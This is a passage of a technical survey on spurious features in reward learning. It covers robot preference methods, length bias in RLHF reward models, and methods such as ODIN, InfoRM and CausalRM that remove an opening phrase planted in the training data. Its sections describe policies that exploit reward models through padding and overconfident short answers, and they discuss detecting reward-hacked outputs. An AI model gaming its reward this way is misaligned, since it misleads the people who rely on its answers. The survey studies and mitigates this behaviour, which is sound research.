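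Dai and colleagues also measured how much effort the method takes from the teacher, which few studies in this literature do. Ten people had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 if they also used markers and speech. Robots trained on a sample of the marked demonstrations delivered the cup more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for robots trained by ordinary imitation, which had slightly more demonstrations to learn from. The participants found the markers easy to use, but eight of the ten had previous experience with robots.

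The method relies on the teacher to name the right objects, but people may forget one or mention one that doesn't matter. It also removes only whole objects, so it can exclude a bowl that always stands next to the cup, but not the colour of a cup that is always red. Marking the mouth would probably not have helped the feeding robot, which already had the mouth's position but misused it.

### Turning a reason into a direction

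A written reason can distinguish between two properties of the same object. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a robot that always sees a large red box and a small blue one. A person who prefers the large red box for its size can say so. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, uses that reason to split the robot's score into two parts.

A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. An encoder turns the recorded behaviour $\tau$ into a representation $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length, and the total score is $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$. ReCouPLe projects the representation onto the reason:

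$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The first part lies along the reason's direction, and the second is the rest. Multiplying each by $\theta$ splits the score into $r_{\parallel}$, which the reason explains, and the unexplained remainder $r_{\perp}$.

In a toy example with two numbers per vector, $\psi = (1, 0)$ represents the reason "the cube is larger" and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$ represents the task. An encoder that has learned to encode colour might represent picking up the large red cube as $(1, 2)$ and picking up the small blue one as $(1, 0)$.

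| Part of the score | Large red cube | Small blue cube | Lead of large cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the reason | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Ordinary training uses only the bottom row. The large cube leads there, so the loss is already low, at 0.26, and training mostly increases the lead. ReCouPLe applies the same loss to the top row, where it is 0.69 because the cubes are tied. It also adds a penalty of 1.44, the square of the lead in the middle row. Together, the two terms push the encoder to separate the cubes only along the reason. If the representations become $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the lead along the reason is 1.6, the loss on that lead is 0.18 and the penalty is 0.

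Another term limits the share of the score that can come from the reason, so that the other part doesn't disappear. A looser variant requires only that the lead along the reason be larger, not that the middle row be equal. It suits data where people have many different reasons and the two attempts differ in other ways that matter.

These formulas don't force the first number to represent size. If the larger cube were always red, the encoder could store redness along the reason's direction and satisfy every term. The experiments make this harder by using the same reason in tasks with opposite colours. The larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, so redness would raise the score in one task and lower it in the other. Like invariant risk minimization, the method benefits from a correlation that changes between environments, and ReCouPLe was trained on at least two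 such tasks in every test with swapped colours.

For each task, a program generated 1,000 comparisons from simulated robots that received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions, or 500 from robots that received camera images. The table gives accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours. The models had trained on two tasks unless otherwise noted. One rival method also used the reasons, but only as an extra training target, without restricting the rest of the score.

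| Method | Picking | Placing | Picking, camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, one task | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% |
| Comparisons only | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% |
| Reasons as an extra target | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% |
| ReCouPLe, equal-score version | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 1.5 times the accuracy comes from comparing 82.0% with 54.0%. Against a model given the same two tasks but no reasons, the ratio is closer to 1.4. With images and four tasks, ReCouPLe reached 96.0% on picking, while training on comparisons alone gave 53.3%. On one of the four tasks without images, ReCouPLe did slightly worse than the rival that used reasons.

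Removing the penalty on the rest of the score lowered average accuracy on swapped colours from 87.2% to 72.6%. Specifying which features matter is apparently much less effective without also training the network to ignore everything else.

Shared reasons also help with new tasks. The researchers trained ReCouPLe on pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested it on lifting without a wall. The equal-score version got 66.3% of comparisons right, against 54.7% for training without reasons. The 66.3% is still modest, since guessing would get 50%. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's reward performed up to twice as well as those trained on the competing rewards.

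People giving feedback need to add a short reason to only some of the comparisons. With reasons on a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on picking with swapped colours was 78.3%, close to the 82.0% with reasons on all of them. The wording can also vary, since training on 16 different phrasings raised accuracy to 86.7%. But a program wrote all the reasons, so they were always relevant, and nobody measured how long people would take to give reasons or how often those reasons would be vague or mistaken.

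The feeding robot might have learned the wrong feature even if a person had given a truthful reason for their preference. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" fits both the distance and the signed difference between spoon and mouth as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. To tell the two apart, someone would still have to compare a run in which the spoon goes behind the head.

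## Reward models that score longer answers higher

Answer length should be among the easiest spurious features to remove. Researchers have suspected it for years, whereas nobody had listed the features in the robot experiments in advance. A program can also measure it by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

### How much of the gain came from length

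In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons and used each reward model to train a language model. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a program wrote both the better and the worse reply. The language models' answers grew longer in all three cases, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

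Sorting the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin shows how much of the rise in reward came from length. The gain within bins was only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, so training had less room to lengthen them.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

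$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each method's answers to the starting model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

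Language-model judges tend to prefer long answers, but that preference alone doesn't explain the second row's results on WebGPT and RLCD, where the answers in the third row were longer and did much worse. Training on the length formula must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers. Without that penalty, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD became even longer, but their win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

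In the WebGPT comparisons, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Most comparisons were hard to learn from, and the model's confidence on them stayed low. When its confidence was high, it usually scored the longer answer higher, including in most of its high-confidence mistakes. This looks like how the image classifiers relied on the easiest feature.

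### When length should count

A rater can have several reasons for choosing the longer answer, and they have different implications for what a method should remove.

| Why the longer answer wins | Role of length | What to remove |
|---|---|---|
| It contains more useful material | Coincidental | The effect of extra words that add nothing |
| Raters like length itself | Swaying | The same effect, though the raters' labels support it |
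| The user asked for a long answer | Core | Nothing |

In the first two cases, padding an answer should not raise its score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar target, that length should not affect the reward when correctness stays the same. The paper explicitly does not require the reward to be neutral towards length overall.

Many methods make reward nearly uncorrelated with length across all answers, because this requires only a token count, whereas checking that two answers have the same content is difficult. But if longer answers contain more useful material on average, an ideal reward would correlate with length.

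### One head for quality and one for length

*ODIN* (2024) introduced a reward model with two linear heads on a shared encoder. One head outputs a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. Their sum has to predict the raters' choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q_c + r^L_c - r^Q_r - r^L_r\big)$$

The subscripts $c$ and $r$ stand for the chosen and rejected answers. Two further terms determine how the heads divide the work:

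$$L_{\text{len}} = \big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell), \qquad L_{\text{orth}} = \big|W_Q \cdot W_L\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. The length loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. The orthogonality loss pushes the two heads' weights, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, towards perpendicular directions in the representation. Because setting $W_Q$ to zero would satisfy both terms, the method also normalises the weights. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only $r^Q$ as the reward.

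A made-up batch of four answers shows what the length loss does. Both splits below add up to the same total scores.

| Answer | Tokens | Total score | Even split, each head | Better split, quality head | Better split, length head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 300 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 400 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Correlation with length | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

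The ranking loss is the same for both splits because it depends only on the totals. The length loss is $0.71 - 0.71 = 0$ for the even split and $0 - 1 = -1$, its minimum, for the other, so training favours the second split. A's total score is lower than D's, but A ranks higher once the length head is removed.

The experiments used 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset and a language model with 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between reward and answer length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. The loss in accuracy is small, given that raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

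The quality head still tended to score longer answers higher. When raters had preferred the shorter answer, its scores matched their choice only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for an ordinary reward model. When they had preferred the longer one, its scores matched 82.4% of the time, down from 86.8%. These figures imply that it scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A likely reason is that the length loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts. If answers to prompts that call for long responses tend to get low scores, the overall correlation can be zero even though the model gives the longer of two answers to the same prompt a higher score.

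*ODIN* compares policies whose answers have about the same average length, so that a judge's preference for longer answers favors neither side. In each comparison, eight college students rated answers to 60 prompts, and they preferred policies trained on the quality head to ones trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty. Training on the quality head did not lower scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

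### The same scores in every length bin

Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relationship. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter condition. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise any difference between the bins' distributions. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb E_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]\big)^2$$

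This takes the function $f$, from a fixed set $\mathcal F$, whose average differs most between the two distributions. If $\mathcal F$ contains only straight lines with a slope of at most 1, the result is the squared difference between the two means. A richer set, such as the one defined by a Gaussian kernel, also detects differences in spread and shape.

In the toy batch, suppose A and B form the short bin and C and D the long one. The total scores average 2.5 in the short bin and 5.5 in the long one, so the straight-line MMD is 9. The quality head's scores average 1 and 2, so their MMD is 1, even though their correlation with length is 0. The MMD penalty would therefore keep pushing the two bins' scores together where the length loss had stopped.

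The full loss adds the penalty for all pairs of bins to the usual ranking loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Wang and colleagues first define $P_m$ as the distribution of representations in bin $m$, but their final formula uses the distribution of rewards. The difference matters because a penalty on the reward can leave information about length in the representation.

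They also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. It allows longer answers to score higher overall if raters chose them more often, whether or not the raters had good reasons.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on the Alpaca dataset with a Llama 3 model. In their plots, policies trained on either version had higher win rates than policies trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty. They also had reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt, and a larger $\lambda$ moved shorter answers up the ranking. This confirms that the penalty works against length, but doesn't determine which $\lambda$ is right.

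The loss in quality shows more clearly in another of their experiments, where the models classified reviews as positive or negative and the spurious feature was a topic instead of length. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised accuracy to at least 94%. On film reviews, the unconditional version raised it from about 74% to 88%, but the conditional version lowered it to about 59%, not far above guessing. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this drop to future work.

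Padding can still affect the reward even when this penalty is zero. If a reward model adds a point for padding, and the longer answers in the data happen to be a point worse in content, rewards can have the same distribution in every length bin. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence from length is necessary but not sufficient for the invariance they want. It is necessary only if the relevant content is independent of length, as they assume, and that assumption fails if explaining more takes more words.

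### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

A direct test would compare a long answer with a short one that has the same content. Wang and colleagues considered such pairs very hard to produce, but Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini write them in bulk. They started with 50,000 comparisons in which raters had preferred the longer answer, and proceeded roughly as follows:

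1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the longer answer A at the length of the shorter answer B, for instance by cutting filler and repetition. It also produces versions of B at A's length.
2. A reference reward model scores the original pair and the rewritten ones. If its preference reverses in more than half of the rewritten pairs, the original pair counts as length-biased.
3. Each reversal in a length-biased pair becomes a training example. If B beats the shortened A, training teaches the reward model to prefer B.
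4. Further examples pair A with a version of the same length but worse content, and teach the reward model to prefer A.

By this test, 47% of the pairs were length-biased. That figure describes a small reference model's preferences on pairs selected because the winner was longer, so it doesn't estimate how often people are biased. The labels in step 3 also come from the model's reversed preference, not from a person. If the rewriting removed something useful from A, B might deserve to win for reasons unrelated to length bias. A classifier checked that the meaning was unchanged, but it accepted over 99% of the rewrites, which could mean that the rewrites preserved the meaning very well or that the check was lenient.

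The table compares an ordinary reward model, the same model after further training on 412,286 of these examples, and Kim and colleagues' own version of the two-head model. The last three rows describe policies trained on each reward and compared with a Llama 2 chat model on AlpacaEval, a set of prompts with an automatic judge.

| Measure | Ordinary | *ODIN*, rebuilt | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
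| Accuracy when people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 46.3% | 49.3% |
| Average accuracy on RewardBench | 48.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Policy's win rate | 28.5% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| Policy's win rate, adjusted for length | 19.0% | 12.2% | 37.2% |
| Average length of policy's answers | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,118 |

The length adjustment raises AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026).

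Training on the rewritten pairs removed a strong preference for length, but left the reward model with close to chance accuracy when the shorter answer was better. All three models were also close to chance on RewardBench, a general test, so their accuracy there could hardly have fallen further. The policy results are more encouraging, because answers about half as long won more often even without the adjustment. It is unclear how a reward model with such low accuracy produced these results. The two-head model may have done poorly partly because it was rebuilt with a 3-billion-parameter language model instead of the original 7-billion-parameter one.

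### What goes out with the length

The main objection to all methods that impose independence is that they discard real quality along with length. Suppose every extra 100 tokens in the toy batch contained a point's worth of useful explanation. The total scores would then be correct, and D would be better than A. The raters' choices and the length loss would not change, so training would still put those points in the length head, and discarding that head would wrongly rank A above D.

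An experiment by Singhal and colleagues seems to support the objection. They removed comparisons until the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one at any difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, accuracy fell by 7 points although the correlation hardly changed.

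One possible explanation is that raters like length itself. A reward model that ignores length would then match their choices less often, so its accuracy would fall even if it had become better at scoring quality. The results for the policy trained on the balanced Stack data fit this explanation. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, yet the judge preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, however, the policy trained on balanced data won only 44% of the time, so the explanation doesn't hold for every dataset.

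Another reply is that a method need not make reward independent of length. Pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths remove only the effect of the extra words, provided the rewriting is faithful. Added data can also weaken the correlation between reward and length without forcing it to zero. When Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which a relevant answer beats an answer to a different question, the correlation on WebGPT fell to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%.

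Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two ways of overcorrecting. If a method subtracts too much, the developer can weaken the correction. Weakening it generally doesn't solve the problem when the method subtracts something partly informative, because any correction of that kind removes some quality.

### Current reward models err in both directions

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including some of the best available, on school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one almost three times as long. A model without length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded.

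All five models failed this test. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance when neither solution was padded, but usually chose the padded solution when there was one. Several newer models became more likely to choose the incorrect solution when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

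The direction of the length bias can also depend on the subject. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, whose method does not require naming the spurious feature, found that standard reward models gave longer maths solutions markedly lower scores. A fixed penalty on length would make this bias worse, but the length loss and the MMD penalty can correct a bias in either direction.

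Measurements of length bias also depend on whether researchers compare answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues proposed a correction that estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites their original result, an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. When Lamparth and colleagues tested the correction on AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four best models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them length mattered more than before the correction.

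A policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the second measurement is more relevant. By that measure, Fein and colleagues found an average correlation strength of 0.10 in five current reward models. They reduced it to 0.04 by removing from the representation a single direction that separates padded answers from concise ones. They didn't train policies with the corrected reward models, but when those models picked the best of 64 answers, the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five. Average accuracy on a harder version of RewardBench fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

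### Shorter answers with more confidence

Removing the effect of length can also push a policy towards another spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the reward

$$\tilde R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four training runs for each value. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have considered the penalty a success.

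Lamparth and colleagues point out that expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models already score answers lower for expressing doubt. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding an expression of doubt to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty could also increase agreement with the user, because across eight language models, replies that sided with a person who was in the wrong were about 125 characters shorter than other replies. In the training runs, however, the penalty did not significantly increase such agreement.

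Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning. Twelve of them trained or selected policies and reported better results, but gave too little information about other spurious features to rule out that another had replaced the original. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting policy's answers.

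## A stock opening phrase and spurious features nobody has named

Developers correct a reward model for length only if someone suspects that length affects its scores. Reward models may also give higher scores to turns of phrase, tones or layouts that no developer has thought to measure, so some researchers are developing methods that need no description of the spurious feature. They test such a method by planting a spurious feature and giving the method no information about it.

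### Planting the phrase

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, faced a test with the words "Sure, here is the response:". The test follows earlier work by Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, and by Wang and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. The researchers trained a language model to begin 80% of its answers with the phrase, and used it as the starting point for the reward models.
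2. They took Anthropic-HH, a set of human comparisons of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, and put the phrase before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones.
3. They trained each reward model on these comparisons.
4. In the test pairs, they put the phrase before 30% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, then measured pairwise accuracy.

The phrase is a coincidental feature, because the researchers added it after the raters had made their choices, but it predicts those choices very well. If the researchers added it to each answer independently, 64% of training pairs have it only in the preferred answer and 4% have it only in the rejected one. The ratio is 16 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the phrase adds $\ln 16$, or about 2.8 points, to an answer's score. Content good enough to win nine comparisons out of ten gives a lead of only 2.2 points.

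In 42% of the test pairs, exactly one answer contains the phrase, and that answer is the preferred one half the time, so the phrase doesn't help predict which answer is better. The standard reward model was 70.6% accurate when it was trained and tested without the phrase. If it chose by the phrase alone in those 42% of pairs and stayed 70.6% accurate on the rest, its accuracy would be about 62%. The measured accuracy was 59.2%, so the model probably relied on the phrase almost completely and also learned less about content.

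### A price on information

An information bottleneck penalises a representation for recording details of the input. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied the idea to reward models. With $X$ for the input, $S$ for the representation and $Y$ for the rater's choice, training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The first term rewards information about the choice. The second penalises whatever else the representation records about the input, and $\beta$ sets the price.

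The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each of 128 numbers. The program draws each number at random using its mean and spread, and the head turns the numbers into a score. Each number adds a penalty of $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, which is 0 if the mean is 0 and the spread is 1 for every input. A number that records whether the phrase is present might have a mean of 1 when it is present, −1 when it is absent, and a spread of 0.5 in both cases, which gives a penalty of 0.82 per answer.

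Recording the phrase improves the objective overall. Used alone, the phrase lowers the average preference loss from 0.69 to 0.37, a gain of 0.32, although the random noise reduces this gain somewhat. At the recommended $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty for recording it is only 0.16 per pair of answers. A core feature with the same frequencies would have the same gain and penalty, so the objective doesn't favor either one. A distractor has the same penalty but no gain. The bottleneck should therefore remove distractors, much as bisimulation removes video backgrounds, and keep good predictors, whether core or spurious.

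Miao and colleagues define spurious features as ones that correlate with the labels but are irrelevant to actual human preferences. Their objective may keep such features because they correlate with the labels.

However, a bottleneck can remove a spurious feature when the core features contain all the available information about the label, because encoding the spurious feature then increases the bottleneck's penalty without improving prediction. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) studied this case for linear classifiers in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. If the core features only partly determine the label, as is usual with human preferences, the bottleneck also needs training environments in which the spurious correlation varies. For a reward model that judges content correctly 70% of the time, the planted phrase would still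 lower the loss by about 0.28. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) makes the related objection that an earlier analysis of bottlenecks covers only spurious features that are independent of the causal ones.

InfoRM nevertheless did well in the paper's own experiments. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred answers from a policy trained with InfoRM to those from one trained with a standard reward model in 54.5% of comparisons, and preferred the standard policy's answers in 12.0%. The two reward models were about equally accurate on held-out Anthropic comparisons, but InfoRM scored 46.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, against 40.6% for the standard model. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote shorter answers. Removing irrelevant details could explain much of this, since a network that can't memorise them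 should score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

The bottleneck may also help detect reward hacking. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that reward-hacked answers tend to lie far from the starting model's answers in InfoRM's representation. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the starting model's answers vary in each direction, and penalized that distance when training the policy. The penalty needs no list of spurious features, but it relies on hacked answers being unusual. The planted phrase would probably escape the penalty, because the starting model already writes it 80% of the time.

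### Splitting the representation

CausalRM extends InfoRM by dividing the representation in two. The scoring part, $z^c$, has 128 numbers and is the only input to the reward head. The leftover part, $z^{nc}$, has 512 numbers and is meant to hold features such as length and style. Both come from the language model's final hidden state $h$, and both have means and spreads as in InfoRM. The full objective is

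$$\min_{\phi,\alpha,\psi,\eta}\ \max_{\omega}\ \ L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda^{c}_{\text{KL}}L^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda^{nc}_{\text{KL}}L^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the language model's weights, $\alpha$ for the layers that produce the two parts, $\psi$ for the reward head, $\eta$ for a decoder and $\omega$ for an adversary.

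| Term | What it measures | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{pref}}$ | Bradley–Terry loss of the reward head | Make the scoring part predict choices | 1 |
| $L^{c}_{\text{KL}}$ | Information in the scoring part | Discourage unnecessary detail | 0.001 |
| $L_{\text{rec}}$ | Error when the decoder rebuilds $h$ from both parts | Stop the encoder from discarding information | 0.001 |
| $L^{nc}_{\text{KL}}$ | Information in the leftover part | Keep its values from growing without limit | 0.001 |
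| $L_{\text{adv}}$ | Bradley–Terry loss of the adversary | Remove information about choices from the leftover part | 0.05 |

The adversary is a linear head that learns to predict the rater's choice from the leftover part alone. A gradient reversal layer sits between the leftover part and the adversary. It passes values forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. A single update therefore makes the adversary better at predicting choices and changes the encoder so that the leftover part is less useful for predicting them.

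### Where the objective sends the phrase

The phrase predicts choices, so including it in the scoring part lowers the preference loss. The bottleneck penalty there is small, about 0.002 per pair for the number described above. In the leftover part, the phrase would help the adversary, so the reversed gradient removes it. The decoder can't rebuild $h$ fully unless one of the parts contains the phrase, so it ends up in the scoring part.

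| Feature | Lowers the preference loss | Helps the adversary | Where the objective favours putting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Yes | Yes | Scoring part |
| Planted phrase | Yes | Yes | Scoring part |
| Distractor | No | No | Leftover part |

The stated rationale for CausalRM thus explains why it would separate features that predict choices from features that don't, but not why it would separate correct facts from the stock opening phrase. If anything, the adversary should concentrate information about the phrase in the part of the representation that determines the score.

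### The measured results

The experiments suggest the opposite. This table shows each method's accuracy on the planted test and the change from its accuracy when trained and tested without the phrase. GoalRM is a rival method that uses a contrastive loss to help the representation distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

| Method | Anthropic-HH test pairs | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
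| Standard reward model | 59.2% (−11.4) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| GoalRM | 62.2% (−8.9) | 56.9% (−3.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

CausalRM also did better than two methods that had the phrase specified in advance, the two-head model and the MMD penalty, which scored 66.7% and 67.1% on the Anthropic pairs.

For mathematics, the researchers planted no spurious feature. They trained reward models to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, then trained policies on those rewards. "Same source" below means the test sets of GSM8K and MATH, the two problem collections that the training data came from. The other five datasets are out of distribution.

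| Method | Reward model, same source | Reward model, other datasets | Policy, same source | Policy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard reward model | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM was less accurate than the standard reward model on some of the datasets behind these averages. On MATH, the harder of the two collections, it scored 58.4% against 60.2%. The gaps were smaller on ASDiv, a set of simpler word problems (89.9% against 90.5%), and on SHP, a set of preferences from online discussions (53.9% against 54.2%). Planting the phrase lowered CausalRM's accuracy on SHP by 3.6 points and InfoRM's by only 0.4, but both ended at about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

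InfoRM's policy did much worse than the model it started from, even though InfoRM as a reward model was only 1.8 points less accurate than the standard one. As training went on, the policy often wrote incomplete solutions without the boxed final answer that the grader checks. This was probably because InfoRM's bottleneck had discarded much of the information about the final answer, which is the most important core feature in the task. In a test that replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged, CausalRM lowered the score in 86.1% of cases, the standard model in 65.0% and InfoRM in 29.1%.

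InfoRM might have done much better with a looser bottleneck. Its recommended $\beta$ of 0.1 came from experiments on dialogue, and the researchers used the same value for mathematics. CausalRM's corresponding weight is 0.001, and its accuracy in mathematics fell when they raised the weight to 0.01.

### Which parts of CausalRM matter

The researchers also removed one component at a time.

| Removed | Planted phrase, Anthropic-HH | Planted phrase, other datasets | Mathematics, other datasets |
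|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.6% | 61.2% | 85.6% |
| Reconstruction | 70.2% | 58.6% | 83.1% |
| Bottleneck on the scoring part | 70.1% | 57.1% | 81.1% |
| Adversary | 67.3% | 57.2% | 81.5% |
| Bottleneck on the leftover part | 63.9% | 59.0% | 81.6% |
| Both bottlenecks | 46.0% | 48.0% | 74.6% |

On the Anthropic pairs, removing the bottleneck on the scoring part made almost no difference, so limiting what the head can see does not explain why the score was protected from the phrase. Removing the bottleneck on the leftover part had a far larger effect, even though the reward head never receives that part. The adversary helped, but without it CausalRM was still 8.1 points ahead of the standard model.

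A model that relies only on the phrase would get 50% of these test pairs right, and the version without either bottleneck did worse than that. Something besides reliance on the phrase must have gone wrong, perhaps unstable training.

Another row in the paper, for CausalRM without the split, should show what the split contributes. But its figures are identical to InfoRM's, and InfoRM used a weight of 0.1 on its bottleneck. If the row is the InfoRM run, it differs from CausalRM in both the split and the bottleneck weight, so the 3.8-point difference on the Anthropic pairs could come from the weight.

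The gains may come from changes to the language model, which produces both parts and is also trained. The adversary is linear and probably picks up the easiest predictor first, which here is the phrase. The reversed gradient then passes through the leftover part into the language model and may weaken its representation of the phrase everywhere, including in the scoring part. This would fit the importance of the adversary and the leftover bottleneck, but it would be a lucky side effect that depends on the spurious feature being easier to detect than the core ones. Alternatively, the random noise may discourage the head from relying too much on any one feature. Researchers could check by training a small network to detect the phrase from the scoring part, but the paper reports no such test.

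### Answers to the wrong question

Liu and colleagues instead give the reward model new information about features nobody has named. Like Singhal and colleagues, they add pairs in which an answer to the actual prompt beats an answer to a different prompt. They also add pairs in which both answers respond to other prompts, and label these as ties. They aim to remove the effect of artifacts, which are properties of the answers that don't depend on the prompt.

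Suppose neither answer addresses the prompt and only one begins with the phrase. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the loss on a tie is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.45 if the phrase adds 2.8 points, so training on ties pushes that bonus down. The same holds for lists, emojis and any other artifact, even those that sway raters, because the designers' rule labels these pairs as ties. Adding the pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%.

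The rule also covers features that should count, such as clear sentences and correct spelling, because a reader can recognise them without the prompt. A flexible network could also fit both kinds of training data by rewarding the phrase in relevant answers and ignoring it in irrelevant ones.

Researchers can also describe what should matter instead of what shouldn't. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts methods that weaken spurious attributes with methods that strengthen intended ones. CROME, an example of the second approach, creates training examples by changing causally relevant attributes of an answer.

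### When data can determine the core features

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the core features are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to a reversible change of coordinates.

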